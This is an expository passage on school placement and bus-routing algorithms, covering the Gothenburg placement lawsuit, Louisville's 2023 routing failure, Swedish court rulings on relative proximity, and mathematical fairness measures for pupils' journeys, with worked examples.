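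This is also why Kronblad asked the administrative court in Gothenburg in May 2020 to review the legality of the code itself, instead of simply appealing her son's placement. If she had won, the city would have had to place all the children again. She argued in an article for FEPS, a European think tank, that individual appeals can't correct systematic errors, since one decision may depend on a faulty decision five steps away. Ben's case shows the difficulty on a small scale, because his appeal would succeed only at Ana's or Cem's expense.

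Kronblad argued that the program had made the decisions automatically, which Swedish municipalities were not allowed to do until July 2022. She also objected to the straight-line distances and to the neglect of parents' wishes. The city replied that the program had only supported human decisions, but submitted no evidence for this. The court ruled that she had "to disprove the claims of the authority". She had statistics on the actual placements, but the court found these insufficient. She didn't have the code, because the city had never answered her requests for it, and the court didn't ask for it.

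Kronblad appealed, arguing that the court should have investigated further or placed the burden of proof on the only party that had the evidence. The appeal court declined to hear the case. She then went to the Supreme Administrative Court and sent it the auditors' report, which supported her on the main points. That court also declined to hear the case, without giving reasons, and no court ever examined the code.

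Most of what is known about the lawsuit comes from the person who lost it, so this account may understate the strength of the city's reasons. Her argument about the burden of proof is still strong, because the city could easily have shown how its program measured distance, while a parent without the code could only infer it from the results.

People disagree about what the case illustrates. In *This is a complaint about bureaucratic smokeblowing, not AI*, a reply to the *Guardian* article, the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, blamed the local authority for leaving the river out of the program's instructions. That is a fair account of the original mistake, and Kronblad largely agrees. She writes that the program contained no artificial intelligence and was easy to understand. Her 2024 paper in *MIS Quarterly*, written with Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring, traces how the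 authority and then the courts avoided looking at the program. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Justice blind to algorithms* reports that the researchers propose new forms of legal recourse. In her chapter, Kronblad asks for a reversed burden of proof and for courts to be able to review code directly. Neither proposal depends on whether the program or the people who ordered it were to blame.

### Louisville, 2023

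Gothenburg's program sent children across the river because it measured the wrong thing, and calculating every distance to the metre would not have prevented this. Louisville's planners used a more suitable measure, based on driving times, loading times and school bell times, which do determine when a child gets to school. But many of the times they predicted were far too short.

The district, which was short of bus drivers, told AlphaRoute that it wanted greater efficiency to improve pupils' experience, with later starts for teenagers, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's notes on this aim began with "reduce bus count". The district had used 770 routes in 2021–22, and the solution AlphaRoute announced in July 2023 used 567 buses. Prismatic Services criticised the company for ignoring crowding and long rides. The criticism about crowding seems a little unfair, since AlphaRoute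 did lower the number of older pupils per bus. But AlphaRoute also noted a maximum ride of 70 minutes for most pupils and 90 for those at magnet schools, specialised schools that draw pupils from across the district. The old target had been 60 minutes. Twenty-two middle and high schools also kept their 7:40 start.

The assumed times made it easier to manage with fewer buses. The district had suggested 60 seconds for each stop, plus 10 seconds for each pupil getting on or off. AlphaRoute noted 30 and 5. Take a run with 10 stops and 50 pupils. By the district's figures, loading takes

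10 × 60 + 50 × 10 = 1,100 seconds

or a little over 18 minutes. By AlphaRoute's figures it takes half that, about 9 minutes. If the district was right, the bus is 9 minutes late after one run and, without any slack in the schedule, more than 27 minutes late after three.

AlphaRoute also cut the buffer before the bell. The district wanted buses to arrive 15 to 20 minutes early, but the company noted 5. A bus running 9 minutes behind schedule would have been on time under the district's rule but late under the company's. With a 5-minute buffer, even a punctual bus left pupils who depended on school breakfast too little time to eat. But the district's own figures were uncertain. It had typed question marks after all three, and the audit doesn't mention anyone timing real stops to check them.

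AlphaRoute also delivered the routes late. The final version arrived around 17 July, and school began on 9 August. Several days before school began, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late, but the official schedule still showed the shorter times.

GPS records show when the buses actually arrived on 9 August. Of the morning arrivals with data, 68 per cent came after the starting bell. The share was 45 per cent at schools that began at 7:40 and 82 per cent at those that began at 9:40. In the afternoon, 57 per cent of the buses arrived after dismissal, and 16 per cent were more than 45 minutes late. Some of these may be false readings, since the district hadn't properly set up the GPS zones around its schools, but the auditors thought it unlikely that all of them were. WDRB's *JCPS responds to audit that blamed district, bus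 route service* reports that some pupils got home at nearly 10 p.m. The station also reported that the district cancelled school for a week.

Who was to blame is still disputed. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that the superintendent, Marty Pollio, at first defended the company's design and blamed how the district had carried it out. AlphaRoute pointed to 5,000 stops that district staff had added to its plan, in some cases without updating the travel times. The auditors replied that staff had to add at least some of these because the plan had left out stops for thousands of pupils, including almost two entire schools (Louisville Public Media, 2024). AlphaRoute called this "100% untrue" and said that fewer than 100 pupils had lacked a morning or afternoon stop, according to another Louisville Public Media report (2024).

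The auditors' estimates for the different kinds of missing or unusable stops add up to about 5,000, which would account for all the additions. But neither the company nor the district could say exactly why staff had added each stop. The two sides also disagree about when the plan was finished. AlphaRoute says it delivered a final product in May and the district then asked for a new one based on new data, as Louisville Public Media (2024) reported. The auditors say the files from May were incomplete.

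The dispute makes it hard to tell how much of the lateness came from the short loading times. Missing stops, unfamiliar routes and late delivery would have caused delays even with perfect predictions. Drivers also had to follow printed directions, which had grown from about 12 pages to more than 30. But all these causes lengthened the actual journey times, and a trial with real buses could have revealed most of them. In Gothenburg, somebody could have found the error without a trial by looking up the walking route for a few children in Majorna.

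The problems in Louisville outlasted the first week. In December 2023 the buses drove 45 per cent more miles than in December 2022, and two-thirds of the principals in the auditors' survey called the transport situation "much worse" than the year before. Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that the district's management disputed parts of the audit and said staff had been working on better routes since August. The district then decided to stop providing buses to magnet schools. This frees drivers for the remaining routes. It can also shorten the average bus ride, partly because the magnet pupils, who had the highest limit on ride times, still have to get to school but are no longer counted in the figures.

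## Near the school, or nearer than the alternative

An authority that measures every route correctly still has to decide which distances should count. When too many children want the same school, it can put those who live nearest first. This is absolute proximity. It can also put first those whose journey would lengthen most if they had to go to the alternative, which is relative proximity. Under relative proximity, each pupil gets a score:

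distance to the alternative − distance to the wanted school

and the highest score wins. A pupil who lives 2 km from the wanted school and 5 km from the alternative scores 3. That beats a pupil who lives next door to the wanted school but only 1 km from the alternative, who scores 1.

The Swedish Education Act mentions neither rule. It puts parents' wishes first, with two exceptions. A municipality must refuse a placement that would set aside another pupil's legitimate claim to a school "near the home". Otherwise it may refuse only if the placement would cause it significant organisational or economic difficulties. Both exceptions remain in the current wording, published in *Lag om ändring i skollagen (2010:800)* (Svensk författningssamling, 2022).

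### The Lund case

The leading case on "near the home" is *HFD 2015 ref 50*, a 2015 decision of Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen). In 2013 the parents of a boy, N., applied for a place for him in preschool class (the school year for six-year-olds) at Byskolan, a school in the municipality of Lund. The municipality relied on the first exception and sent him to another school, Uggleskolan. N. lived 2.2 km from Byskolan and 3.2 km from Uggleskolan. Some of the pupils admitted to Byskolan lived 650 metres from it and 900 metres from Uggleskolan.

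The municipality said it had given the places to the applicants who lived nearest, apart from three exceptions for traffic safety that hadn't affected N. He also lived far enough from both schools to be entitled to a school bus, so in its view the two schools were equivalent for him. The parents replied that the municipality had read "near" as "nearest". They said it had given out places in order of distance from the school until none were left, without considering what would happen to the remaining children. They also thought it unreasonable that a child could lose the right to choose a school because of being entitled to a bus.

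The argument about the bus has some merit, because at 30 km/h a bus covers the extra kilometre in two minutes, while a child walking at 80 metres a minute needs about three for the extra 250 metres. Losing the place might therefore have added less time to N.'s journey than to that of the pupil he wanted to replace. But changing schools can affect more than travel time. In a companion case decided the same day, Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen's *Mål nr 7810-13* (2015), the parents of a girl refused a place at Byskolan said that she would have to get off the school bus she shared with her brother and friends and change to another alone.

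The administrative court in Malmö annulled N.'s placement, and the appeal court in Gothenburg upheld that judgment by three votes to two. The two dissenters thought that a municipality could rank children by absolute proximity as long as it respected the Act, and that N. had still been given a place at a school near home. The national association of local authorities agreed with them, and added that a municipality shouldn't have to move one pupil to make room for another.

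The National Agency for Education took a position in between. It argued that if every child lives within a reasonable distance of another school, neither the children nearest the school they want nor those farthest away have a right to priority. The municipality may choose its own principle, but it must consider the consequences for all the children and make exceptions when the result is unreasonable for one of them.

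In September 2015 the Supreme Administrative Court found that the municipality could not lawfully base its decision on the first exception. That exception applies only when another pupil would otherwise be left without a place at a school near home, and nothing in the case showed that the admitted pupils would have been left without one if they had not got into Byskolan. Municipalities may define "near the home" themselves, taking account of factors such as the pupils' ages and the distances to the available schools. But the first exception doesn't allow them to prefer pupils just because they live nearest to a school.

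The court left open whether Lund could have refused N. under the second exception, because it could not hear appeals against such decisions, which go to a separate national board. It called this division of appeals unfortunate. The second exception covers difficulties, most obviously a full school, where the municipality has to select among the applicants. The court said that the selection must be objective, factual and non-discriminatory, and take account of what is best overall for all the pupils involved. N.'s preschool year had also ended long before, and the court closed the case as lapsed. It therefore neither ordered Lund to use relative proximity nor ruled out absolute proximity under the second exception.

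The girl's parents had lost in both lower courts. Judges in this kind of review may consider only the facts that the appellant raised before the deadline, and the facts her parents had raised did not show that the decision was unlawful. The Supreme Administrative Court agreed with the lower courts. Because of this limit on the facts, two families could challenge the same ranking at the same school and get different results.

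Relative proximity has since become common. Järfälla kommun (2025), a municipality near Stockholm, bases its rules on an appeal court judgment that accepted this form of priority. The economists Andersson, Kessel and Olme (2025) write in *Så kan skolvalet för grundskolan förbättras med några enkla åtgärder* that the national appeals board now expects municipalities to use relative proximity as their main way of selecting pupils.

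### Why relative proximity shortens the total

Suppose N. and one of the pupils with the 650-metre walk compete for the last place at Byskolan, and the loser goes to Uggleskolan.

| Rule | Who gets the place | N.'s journey | Other pupil's journey | Total | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute proximity | The other pupil | 3.2 km | 0.65 km | 3.85 km | 3.2 km |
| Relative proximity | N. | 2.2 km | 0.9 km | 3.1 km | 2.2 km |

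N. scores 1 km and the other pupil scores 0.25 km. Using relative proximity reduces the total distance by the difference, 0.75 km.

The same holds for any number of pupils if there are only two schools and the number of places to fill at each is fixed. Let w be a pupil's distance to the wanted school and v the distance to the alternative. If every pupil went to the alternative, the total would be the sum of all the v's. Each pupil who moves to the wanted school reduces it by v − w, so

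total = Σ v (all pupils) − Σ (v − w) (admitted pupils)

The first sum is the same whoever gets in, so the total is lowest when the second sum is highest. This happens when the school admits the pupils with the largest differences. Replacing one of them with a pupil who has a smaller difference raises the total by the gap between the two differences. Since the number of pupils is fixed, the plan with the lowest total also has the lowest average.

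At North, Ben scores 20 minutes, Ana 15, Cem 10 and Dia −5. If all four went to South, they would travel 105 minutes in total. Admitting Ben and Ana to North cuts the total by 35 minutes, to the 70 found earlier. Absolute proximity selects the same two, because they live nearest to North. The rules choose different children if North has only one place and South has three. Absolute proximity admits Ana, for a total of 90 minutes, and relative proximity admits Ben, for a total of 85. Cem travels 45 minutes under either rule.

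### When the alternative is full

The derivation works only if v is the distance to the school that a refused pupil will attend. With two schools, that is the other school, but with three or more, the nearest alternative may be full.

Suppose two pupils both live 1 km from a school with one remaining place. The first has another school 1.5 km from home, and the second has one 2 km away. Relative proximity gives the place to the second pupil, because the alternative would add 1 km to that pupil's journey and only 0.5 km to the first's. But if the first pupil's alternative is full and the nearest free place is 6 km away, the two journeys add up to 7 km. The total would have been 3 km if the first pupil had been given the place.

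The first pupil can still apply to the school 1.5 km away, but has little chance of getting in. Järfälla and Uppsala, a city north of Stockholm, subtract the distance to the wanted school from the distance to the nearest other school, so the score is zero or negative for any school except the one nearest to home. This pupil's score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 km, because the nearest other school is the one that has just turned the pupil down. Children for whom the second school is the nearest score zero or more and go first. A pupil can therefore narrowly miss a place at the nearest school and then start far down the list at the next. Järfälla uses deferred acceptance, which can't correct this because it takes the priorities as given.

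To find the lowest total across several schools, a program has to consider all the pupils and places together. A municipality that wants a simple score can instead choose a different comparison. One definition that Andersson and colleagues found in Swedish municipalities guarantees every pupil a school and measures relative proximity against that school. The alternative is then a place the pupil can actually have, but the municipality has to keep enough places free to honour the guarantees. Another definition compares the wanted school with the next one on the family's list. This is easier to exploit, since a family could raise its score by ranking a remote school second, at the risk of being assigned to it.

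### When the longest journey gets longer

In the Lund example, relative proximity reduced both the total and the longest journey. It doesn't always do both. Suppose X lives 100 metres from the wanted school and 900 from the alternative, while Y lives 2,000 metres from the wanted school and 2,500 from the alternative. X scores 800 and Y scores 500, so X gets the place. The total is then 2,600 metres, compared with 2,900 if Y had got it, but the longest journey is 2,500 metres instead of 2,000.

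Absolute proximity would also have chosen X. Y could win only under a rule that took account of how long the journey already was. Relative proximity helped N. because losing the place would have added more distance to his journey than to the other pupil's, and his long journey affected his score only through that added distance.

The history of the Swedish Act contains both concerns. In the Lund decision, Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen recalled the principles of 1991, which gave places first to the pupils for whom a school was the nearest. If they didn't all fit, the municipality had to find the best overall solution for the journeys of those affected. That comes close to minimising the total, though "best overall" could mean something else. The same preparatory documents added that one family's wish for another school must not seriously worsen the journey of a child who would otherwise have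 had the place. This is closer to a cap on the increase in a child's journey, but it doesn't specify a maximum.

### How Uppsala combines the rules

Uppsala kommun's *Relativ närhet*, a leaflet for parents, works through three contests between two pupils:

| Example | Pupil | To the wanted school | To the alternative | Score | Gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 700 m | 850 m | 150 | Yes |
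| 1 | 2 | 500 m | 600 m | 100 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 400 m | 200 m | −200 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 450 m | 600 m | 150 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 800 m | 300 m | −500 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 900 m | 100 m | −800 | No |

In the first two examples, the pupil who lives farther from the wanted school gets the place. In the third, both pupils live closer to another school. Giving the place to pupil 1 makes the total distance 900 metres, compared with 400 if both went to their alternatives. Relative proximity determines which pupil gets the place both families want, but a program that only minimised total distance would give it to neither.

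The score comes fairly late in Uppsala's order of priority. According to Uppsala kommun's *Kriterier för val och placering i förskoleklass, grundskola och anpassad grundskola* (2025), an oversubscribed school takes resident pupils in this order:

1. Pupils who have no other school near home. "Near" means within 2 km up to grade 3 and within 4 km in grades 4 to 9. Pupils with no school within the limit get priority at the nearest one in their school-bus area.
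2. Other pupils who have applied to the school.
3. Pupils who haven't applied to it.

If a group is too large for the remaining places, younger children with a sibling in the early grades go first, followed by the pupils with the highest relative proximity. Absolute distance breaks ties, and a lottery settles any that remain. Stenungsund municipality, on the west coast, uses many of the same criteria but ranks siblings after both relative proximity and absolute distance, so having a brother or sister at the school matters only if two pupils tie on both.

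Uppsala's first group can reverse the result for X and Y. In the early grades, Y has only one school within 2 km, if exactly 2,000 metres counts, while X has two. Y therefore gets the place before anyone compares their scores. From grade 4, both schools are within the limit for both pupils, and X wins again. N. had no school within 2 km, so he would also have had priority under these rules if Byskolan was the nearest school in his bus area.

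The municipality added this group after the national appeals board overturned several placements from 2023. Uppsala kommun's *Revidering av Kriterier för placering i förskoleklass, grundskola och anpassad grundskola* (2024) explains that the board objected to how Uppsala treated children who had made no choice or got none of their choices. The board thought the municipality had given too little weight to the wishes of families who did apply. Officials proposed putting applicants first, and expected the other children to be placed somewhat farther from home. Priority for those with only one school was meant to keep them from being placed too far away. The original version counted schools within the pupil's bus area, and the distance limits came later.

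A municipality has to write such a guarantee into its rules before using it. Gothenburg guaranteed four pupils places at a school because they had at most one school near home, and refused a girl whose older brother had a place there. The administrative court, Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg, annulled her placement in *Mål nr 3393-24* (2024) because the city's adopted rules put siblings first and did not mention guaranteed places. The judgment doesn't prevent Gothenburg from adding one to its rules.

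### What changed in Malmö

In 2019–20 the Swedish city of Malmö switched from catchment areas to relative proximity when assigning pupils who were starting grade 7 at a new school. A railway around the city had opened in December 2018. Researchers tried to separate how each change affected which schools teenagers could reach.

They divided the city into squares, mostly 250 metres wide, and calculated journeys from each square to each school on foot and by public transport. They used the median travel time for departures between 7:20 and 7:40, and counted a school as reachable if the journey took no more than 30 minutes. For each school, they compared the people living in its old catchment area with those living within reach of it, using the 2018 timetable and then the 2019 one.

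The switch from catchment areas made a large difference. It put better-off areas within reach of schools with poorer catchment areas, and poorer areas within reach of schools in richer ones. The railway changed much less. Around Rosengård, a station on the line, the number of reachable schools even fell, possibly because buses on a nearby road had become less frequent. The researchers thought the city could become less segregated but doubted that it would, because richer families have more time and better means to travel.

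We can learn little about relative proximity itself from these results, because the calculation left out applications, limits on places and any comparison between the school a pupil wanted and the alternative. A lottery open to the whole city would have produced the same figures. Areas within 30 minutes of different schools also overlap heavily, so their average incomes would tend to converge under any policy that opened the schools to everyone. The researchers thought the new policy had probably lengthened journeys, but they didn't measure the journeys pupils actually made.

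### Do remote families gain too much?

Some people object that relative proximity favours families who live far from every other school. They are partly right. A child who lives beside a school on the edge of town, with the next one 5 km away, scores almost 5 km and is nearly certain of a place. A child in the centre with several schools close by scores low at all of them, and can lose a place at a school 300 metres from home to someone who lives much farther away.

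But living far from everything isn't enough. A child who lives 5 km from the wanted school and 5.5 km from the alternative scores only half a kilometre. There is also an upper limit to the score. A pupil can always reach the alternative by going to the wanted school first, so if D is the distance between the two schools,

v ≤ w + D, and therefore v − w ≤ D

On a road that runs from the alternative to the wanted school and on out of town, a child living 200 metres beyond the wanted school and another living 3 km beyond it both score exactly D. Uppsala's tie-break gives the place to the nearer child. The advantage comes from living on the side of the wanted school that faces away from the alternative, and a family gains nothing more by moving farther out along the road.

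Andersson and colleagues count this as a merit because it solves a problem for pupils at the edge of a municipality. Under absolute proximity, such a pupil can lose a place at the only nearby school to children who have another school close by. The case for protecting the remote child is strong if the alternative adds 5 km to that child's journey and only 300 metres to the other's. It is weaker when the remote child takes a bus anyway and the central child would have to cross a dangerous road.

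The economists complain that relative proximity protects pupils too little. A high score improves a child's chances compared with other applicants, but the formula doesn't guarantee a school near home. They want each municipality to define which schools are near for each pupil, and to give pupils priority at those schools whether or not they applied. "Near" could mean within a set distance in towns and the nearest school with a bus service in the countryside. Järfälla does almost the opposite, treating the outcome of relative proximity as the norm for what counts as "near the home". Taken literally, this would make it hard to say that any placement isn't near, although the municipality also offers bus passes or school transport to pupils whose school can't be considered near.

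How much any of these rules matters depends on how many schools are full. Andersson and colleagues estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of Swedish pupils don't get the municipal school they ranked first. *School Choice Priority Structures and School Segregation* (Kessel and Olme, 2018) simulates assignments in Botkyrka, south of Stockholm, where schools had plenty of spare places. It compares absolute proximity with a system that reserved places for underrepresented groups. The average distance to school was 957 metres under absolute proximity and only about 40 metres more with reserved places, but different families gained from each. The paper doesn't simulate relative proximity, so it is unclear which families there would gain from it.

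## The average, the longest journey and the measures in between

Relative proximity keeps the total journey low, but it can give the longest journey to a pupil who already lives far away, as happened to Y. Whether that makes a plan better or worse depends on how the authority combines the pupils' journeys. The best-known options are the average rule and the longest-journey rule. Several others lie between them, and a few measure something else.

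### The formulas

Let d₁, d₂, …, dₙ be the journeys of the n pupils under one plan.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average | (1/n) × Σ dᵢ |
| Longest journey | max dᵢ |
| Leximin | Compare the longest journeys; if they tie, the second longest, and so on |
| Journeys over a threshold T | Number of pupils with dᵢ > T |
| q-th percentile | Smallest t such that at least q per cent of pupils have dᵢ ≤ t |
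| Sum of powers | Σ dᵢᵖ, with p greater than 1 |
| Gini coefficient | Σᵢ Σⱼ abs(dᵢ − dⱼ) / (2n × Σ dᵢ) |

Here abs means the size of a difference, ignoring its sign. Lower numbers are better for every measure except leximin, which ranks plans instead of giving each one a number. The name leximin comes from the sharing of benefits, where the worst-off person has the minimum, although with journeys the worst-off pupil has the maximum.

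Some of these measures are easier to compute than others. In an assignment model like Boston's, the length d of each possible journey is a fixed input. To minimise the sum of squares, the programmer squares every length in advance and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. To count journeys over 30 minutes, the programmer replaces each length above the threshold with 1 and every other length with 0. The longest journey isn't a sum, so the programmer adds a variable z and a constraint z ≥ d × x for each pupil and school, where x is 1 if the pupil goes there and 0 otherwise. The program then minimises z. Leximin takes a series of runs, as Chen and Hooker explain, because the program has to fix the worst-off person's outcome before it optimises the second worst-off person's.

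### The four pupils under each rule

The names in the first column are the two pupils who go to North.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Cem | Dia | Total | Longest | Sum of squares | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben | 5 | 10 | 45 | 10 | 70 | 45 | 2,250 | 0.43 |
| Ben–Cem | 20 | 10 | 35 | 10 | 75 | 35 | 1,825 | 0.28 |
| Ana–Cem | 5 | 30 | 35 | 10 | 80 | 35 | 2,250 | 0.34 |
| Cem–Dia | 20 | 30 | 35 | 15 | 100 | 35 | 2,750 | 0.18 |

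The table omits two of the six possible plans, Ana–Dia and Ben–Dia. Both are worse than Ana–Ben for two pupils and better for nobody.

The average rule selects Ana–Ben, with an average of 17.5 minutes. The longest-journey rule rules out that plan because Cem would travel 45 minutes, but the other three plans tie. A program that minimises only the longest journey might therefore return Cem–Dia, even though Ben–Cem dominates it. Under Cem–Dia, Ben travels 20 minutes more and Dia 5 minutes more than under Ben–Cem, and nobody travels less.

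Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-longest journeys. It selects Ben–Cem, under which that journey is 20 minutes, compared with 30 under the other two. An authority could also break the tie by choosing the lowest total, which gives the same answer here but not always. Suppose one plan has journeys of 35, 30, 5 and 5 minutes, and another has 35, 20, 20 and 15. The first has the lower total, but leximin selects the second because its second-longest journey is shorter.

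Counting journeys over 30 minutes doesn't distinguish the plans, since each has one. If the authority counts journeys of 30 minutes *or more*, Ben's journey brings the count to two under Ana–Cem and Cem–Dia. With a threshold of 15 minutes, Ana–Ben does best, with one long journey. With a threshold of 40 minutes, Ana–Ben is the only one of the four plans with any long journeys. The count also stays the same whether Cem travels for 45 minutes or two hours.

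Percentiles have a similar weakness. For four pupils, the 75th percentile is the third-shortest journey, which is 10 minutes under Ana–Ben, 20 under Ben–Cem and 30 under the other two. Ana–Ben scores best because the measure leaves out Cem, whose journey could double without affecting it. In a district of 10,000 pupils, the 95th percentile likewise does not depend on how long the 500 longest journeys are. It describes most long journeys reasonably well and is less sensitive than the maximum to a single wrong address, but as an objective it does not reward shortening the very longest journeys.

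### Medians and centres

The contrast between the average and the longest journey goes back to the problem of where to build facilities. In 1964 S. L. Hakimi's *Optimum Locations of Switching Centers and the Absolute Centers and Medians* considered a network of points joined by lines. Hakimi used the median, the location with the lowest total distance to all the points, to place a switching centre in a communication network. He used the centre, the location whose farthest point is as near as possible, to place a police station on a highway system.

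Hakimi showed that the best place for the switching centre is always at one of the network's points, while the best place for the police station may lie between intersections. Suppose nine families live at one end of a 10-kilometre road and one family lives at the other. If the school is beside the nine, the total distance and the longest journey are both 10 kilometres. Each kilometre the school moves towards the tenth family shortens that family's journey by one kilometre and lengthens each of the other nine by one, so the total rises by eight. But the longest journey falls until the school reaches the middle of the road, where every family travels 5 kilometres and the total is 50.

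A year later, *Optimum Distribution of Switching Centers in a Communication Network* extended the median to several facilities. It also covers the problem of finding the fewest police officers needed to keep everyone within a given distance of one. This turns the threshold into a constraint, or cap.

These problems are now called k-median and k-centre, where k is the number of facilities. *A Center in Your Neighborhood* (2019) discusses them alongside k-means, which minimises the sum of squared distances, and then proposes dividing each person's distance by a radius that reflects how densely people live nearby and looking for the worst ratio. Someone in a remote place can then have a long journey without making the plan look unfair. A simple school version would divide each pupil's journey by the shortest one available to that pupil. Under Ana–Ben the worst ratio is Cem's, 45/35 or about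 1.3. Under Ben–Cem it is Ana's, 20/5 or 4. This measure selects Ana–Ben, even though it has the longest journey, because Cem lives far from both schools anyway.

Geographers have applied the median problem to schools. *Assessing Spatial Aspects of School Location-Allocation in Copenhagen* (Møller-Jensen, 1998) modelled two school districts in the north of the city. With the existing boundaries, the average distance to school was 641 metres. Filling each school from the nearest streets outwards, regardless of the boundaries, reduced this to 612 metres but left 39 pupils without a school because nearby schools were full. With no limits on school size, the average was 574 metres, and one new school at the best site would have lowered it to 500.

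Møller-Jensen thought total distance was a suitable objective for shopping centres, but that planning for public facilities also had to protect people in remote areas. He suggested either limiting the length of individual journeys or using a power function of distance. Both would place schools closer to thinly populated areas.

### Between the average and the longest journey

Raising journey times to a power greater than one gives each extra minute more weight on longer journeys. With squares, a minute added to a 40-minute journey counts about four times as much as a minute added to a 10-minute one. Ben–Cem is then better than Ana–Ben because its sum of squares is lower, at 1,825 compared with 2,250.

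The switch comes well before p reaches 2. Ben and Dia have the same journeys under both plans, so only Ana's and Cem's matter:

| p | Ana–Ben: 5ᵖ + 45ᵖ | Ben–Cem: 20ᵖ + 35ᵖ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 55 |
| 1.3 | 149.1 | 150.8 |
| 1.35 | 179.3 | 178.5 |
| 2 | 2,050 | 1,625 |

At p = 1.35, a minute on a 40-minute journey counts only about 1.6 times as much as one on a 10-minute journey. Even this modest priority for long journeys sends Cem rather than Ana to North. With a very high p, the longest journey outweighs all the others, and the plans rank as they do under leximin. The ranking already shifts in that direction between squares and cubes. The dominated plan Cem–Dia scores worse than Ana–Ben with squares but better with cubes (81,250 against 93,250, where lower is better), although its total is 30 minutes higher.

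Bektaş and Letchford, in *Using ℓp-norms for Fairness in Combinatorial Optimisation*, recommend minimising a sum of powers when sharing out work, after finding in early experiments that minimising the plain sum often gave very unfair results. They suggest that this happens when an extra task adds less to the total if it goes to somebody who is already busy. School buses may have the same problem. Adding a stop in a village that a bus already passes adds little to the total, so the plan with the lowest total may put many stops on one long route.

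Their survey also covers rules that mix the average and the maximum more directly. One adds up the k longest journeys. With k = 1 this is the longest-journey rule, and with k = n it is the average rule. For the four pupils it produces a tie in between, because the two longest journeys add up to 55 minutes under both Ana–Ben and Ben–Cem, and the three longest to 65. Another rule minimises

λ × longest journey + (1 − λ) × average journey

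where λ (lambda) is a weight between 0 and 1. Ben–Cem shortens the longest journey by 10 minutes and lengthens the average by 1.25, so it wins as soon as λ exceeds 1/9. Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, object that this weight is hard to interpret, beyond the fact that a higher value gives the maximum more importance. The same could be said of p.

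Another drawback of powers is that the result depends on which minutes are counted. Suppose the authority uses p = 1.4 and counts only travel time, so that Ben–Cem wins. If it then includes a ten-minute wait that every pupil has at school, Ana–Ben wins, even though the wait is the same for everyone under both plans. The wait lengthens the short journeys by a larger proportion than Cem's, so Cem's journey has less relative weight.

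Horton and colleagues use a measure without this problem, the Kolm–Pollak equally-distributed equivalent. It is the journey length that would be just as bad, if everyone had it, as the actual mixture of long and short journeys:

(1/β) × ln[(1/n) × Σ e^(β × dᵢ)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and β (beta) sets the priority for long journeys. If β is 0.05 per minute, the weight of an extra minute doubles with roughly every 14 minutes of travel. The result is then 25.2 minutes for Ana–Ben and 21.6 for Ben–Cem, compared with plain averages of 17.5 and 18.75. A ten-minute wait for everyone raises both results by exactly ten minutes and leaves the order unchanged.

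This formula can be optimised as a sum, because the plan that minimises it also minimises Σ e^(β × dᵢ). The programmer can calculate each term in advance, as with squares. Horton and colleagues solved a problem for New York City with more than 200 million yes-or-no variables. In their tests, minimising the measure greatly shortened the distances for the worst-off residents while keeping the average close to its minimum. Those tests concerned supermarkets and polling places, and assigning school places may be harder because one child's place can depend on another's.

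### Why the Gini coefficient favours long journeys

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the journeys are in proportion to their average. It is 0 if they are all equal. Among the four pupils' plans, Cem–Dia, the dominated one, has the lowest value. Compared with Ben–Cem, the Cem–Dia plan lengthens two short journeys, which brings them closer to Cem's.

*Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (Walsh, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Adapted to a one-kilometre road, it has one pupil living at each end and eight in the middle. If the school is in the middle, eight pupils have no journey and the other two travel half a kilometre each, so the Gini coefficient is 0.8. If the school moves to one end, the total distance rises from 1 kilometre to 5, but the coefficient falls to 0.18 because most pupils now have the same half-kilometre journey.

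Walsh's solution is to measure the inequality of benefits instead of distances. He defines the benefit as the greatest possible distance minus the actual one. In his example, this favours the school in the middle. With the four pupils, the result depends on the maximum journey time used. If the maximum is 45 minutes, Ben–Cem has the lowest coefficient, at 0.20 against 0.22 for Cem–Dia. If it is 60 minutes, Cem–Dia again has the lowest, but narrowly, at 0.125 against 0.129. A higher maximum raises everyone's calculated benefit, so differences in the average matter less.

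An authority can reasonably publish the Gini coefficient to describe inequality. Using it as the only objective is a mistake if the aim is short journeys, because a program can lower it by lengthening journeys.

### Which properties the rules have

The examples suggest three useful tests for a rule. It should not choose a dominated plan. Many people also think it should favour a transfer to the worse-off. For example, if one pupil travels 10 minutes and another 40, changing the journeys to 20 and 30 minutes keeps the total the same but helps the pupil with the longer journey. Finally, the rule's choice between two plans should not depend on pupils whose journeys are the same under both.

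| Rule | Can it return a dominated plan? | Effect of a transfer to the worse-off | Do unaffected pupils matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | No | None | No |
| Longest journey | Yes, in a tie | Improves the score or leaves it unchanged | Yes |
| Leximin | No | Improves the ranking | No |
| Journeys over a threshold | Yes, in a tie | Can worsen the score | No |
| Percentile | Yes, in a tie | Can worsen the score | Yes |
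| Sum of powers (p > 1) | No | Improves the score | No |
| Gini coefficient | Yes, even without a tie | Improves the score | Yes |

The transfer from 10 and 40 minutes to 20 and 30 raises the number of journeys over 15 minutes from one to two, so a threshold can penalise a change that helps the worse-off pupil. Chen and Hooker list the longest-journey rule in their tables as passing the transfer test, while Horton and colleagues say it fails, because they define the test differently. Chen and Hooker require only that a transfer never makes the score worse, which even the average satisfies. Horton and colleagues require an improvement, and the longest journey doesn't change if the transfer is between two pupils with shorter journeys.

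Even a pupil whose journey is the same under every plan can affect which plan is chosen. Suppose we add a fifth pupil, Eli, who is in this position. If Eli travels 5 minutes, the longest-journey rule still rules out Ana–Ben. If Eli travels 50 minutes, all the plans tie, and the rule no longer gives a reason to spare Cem the extra ten minutes. The 75th percentile also depends on Eli's journey, favouring Ana–Ben when it is short and ruling it out when it is long. Leximin handles Eli better because, when the longest journeys tie, it compares the next-longest.

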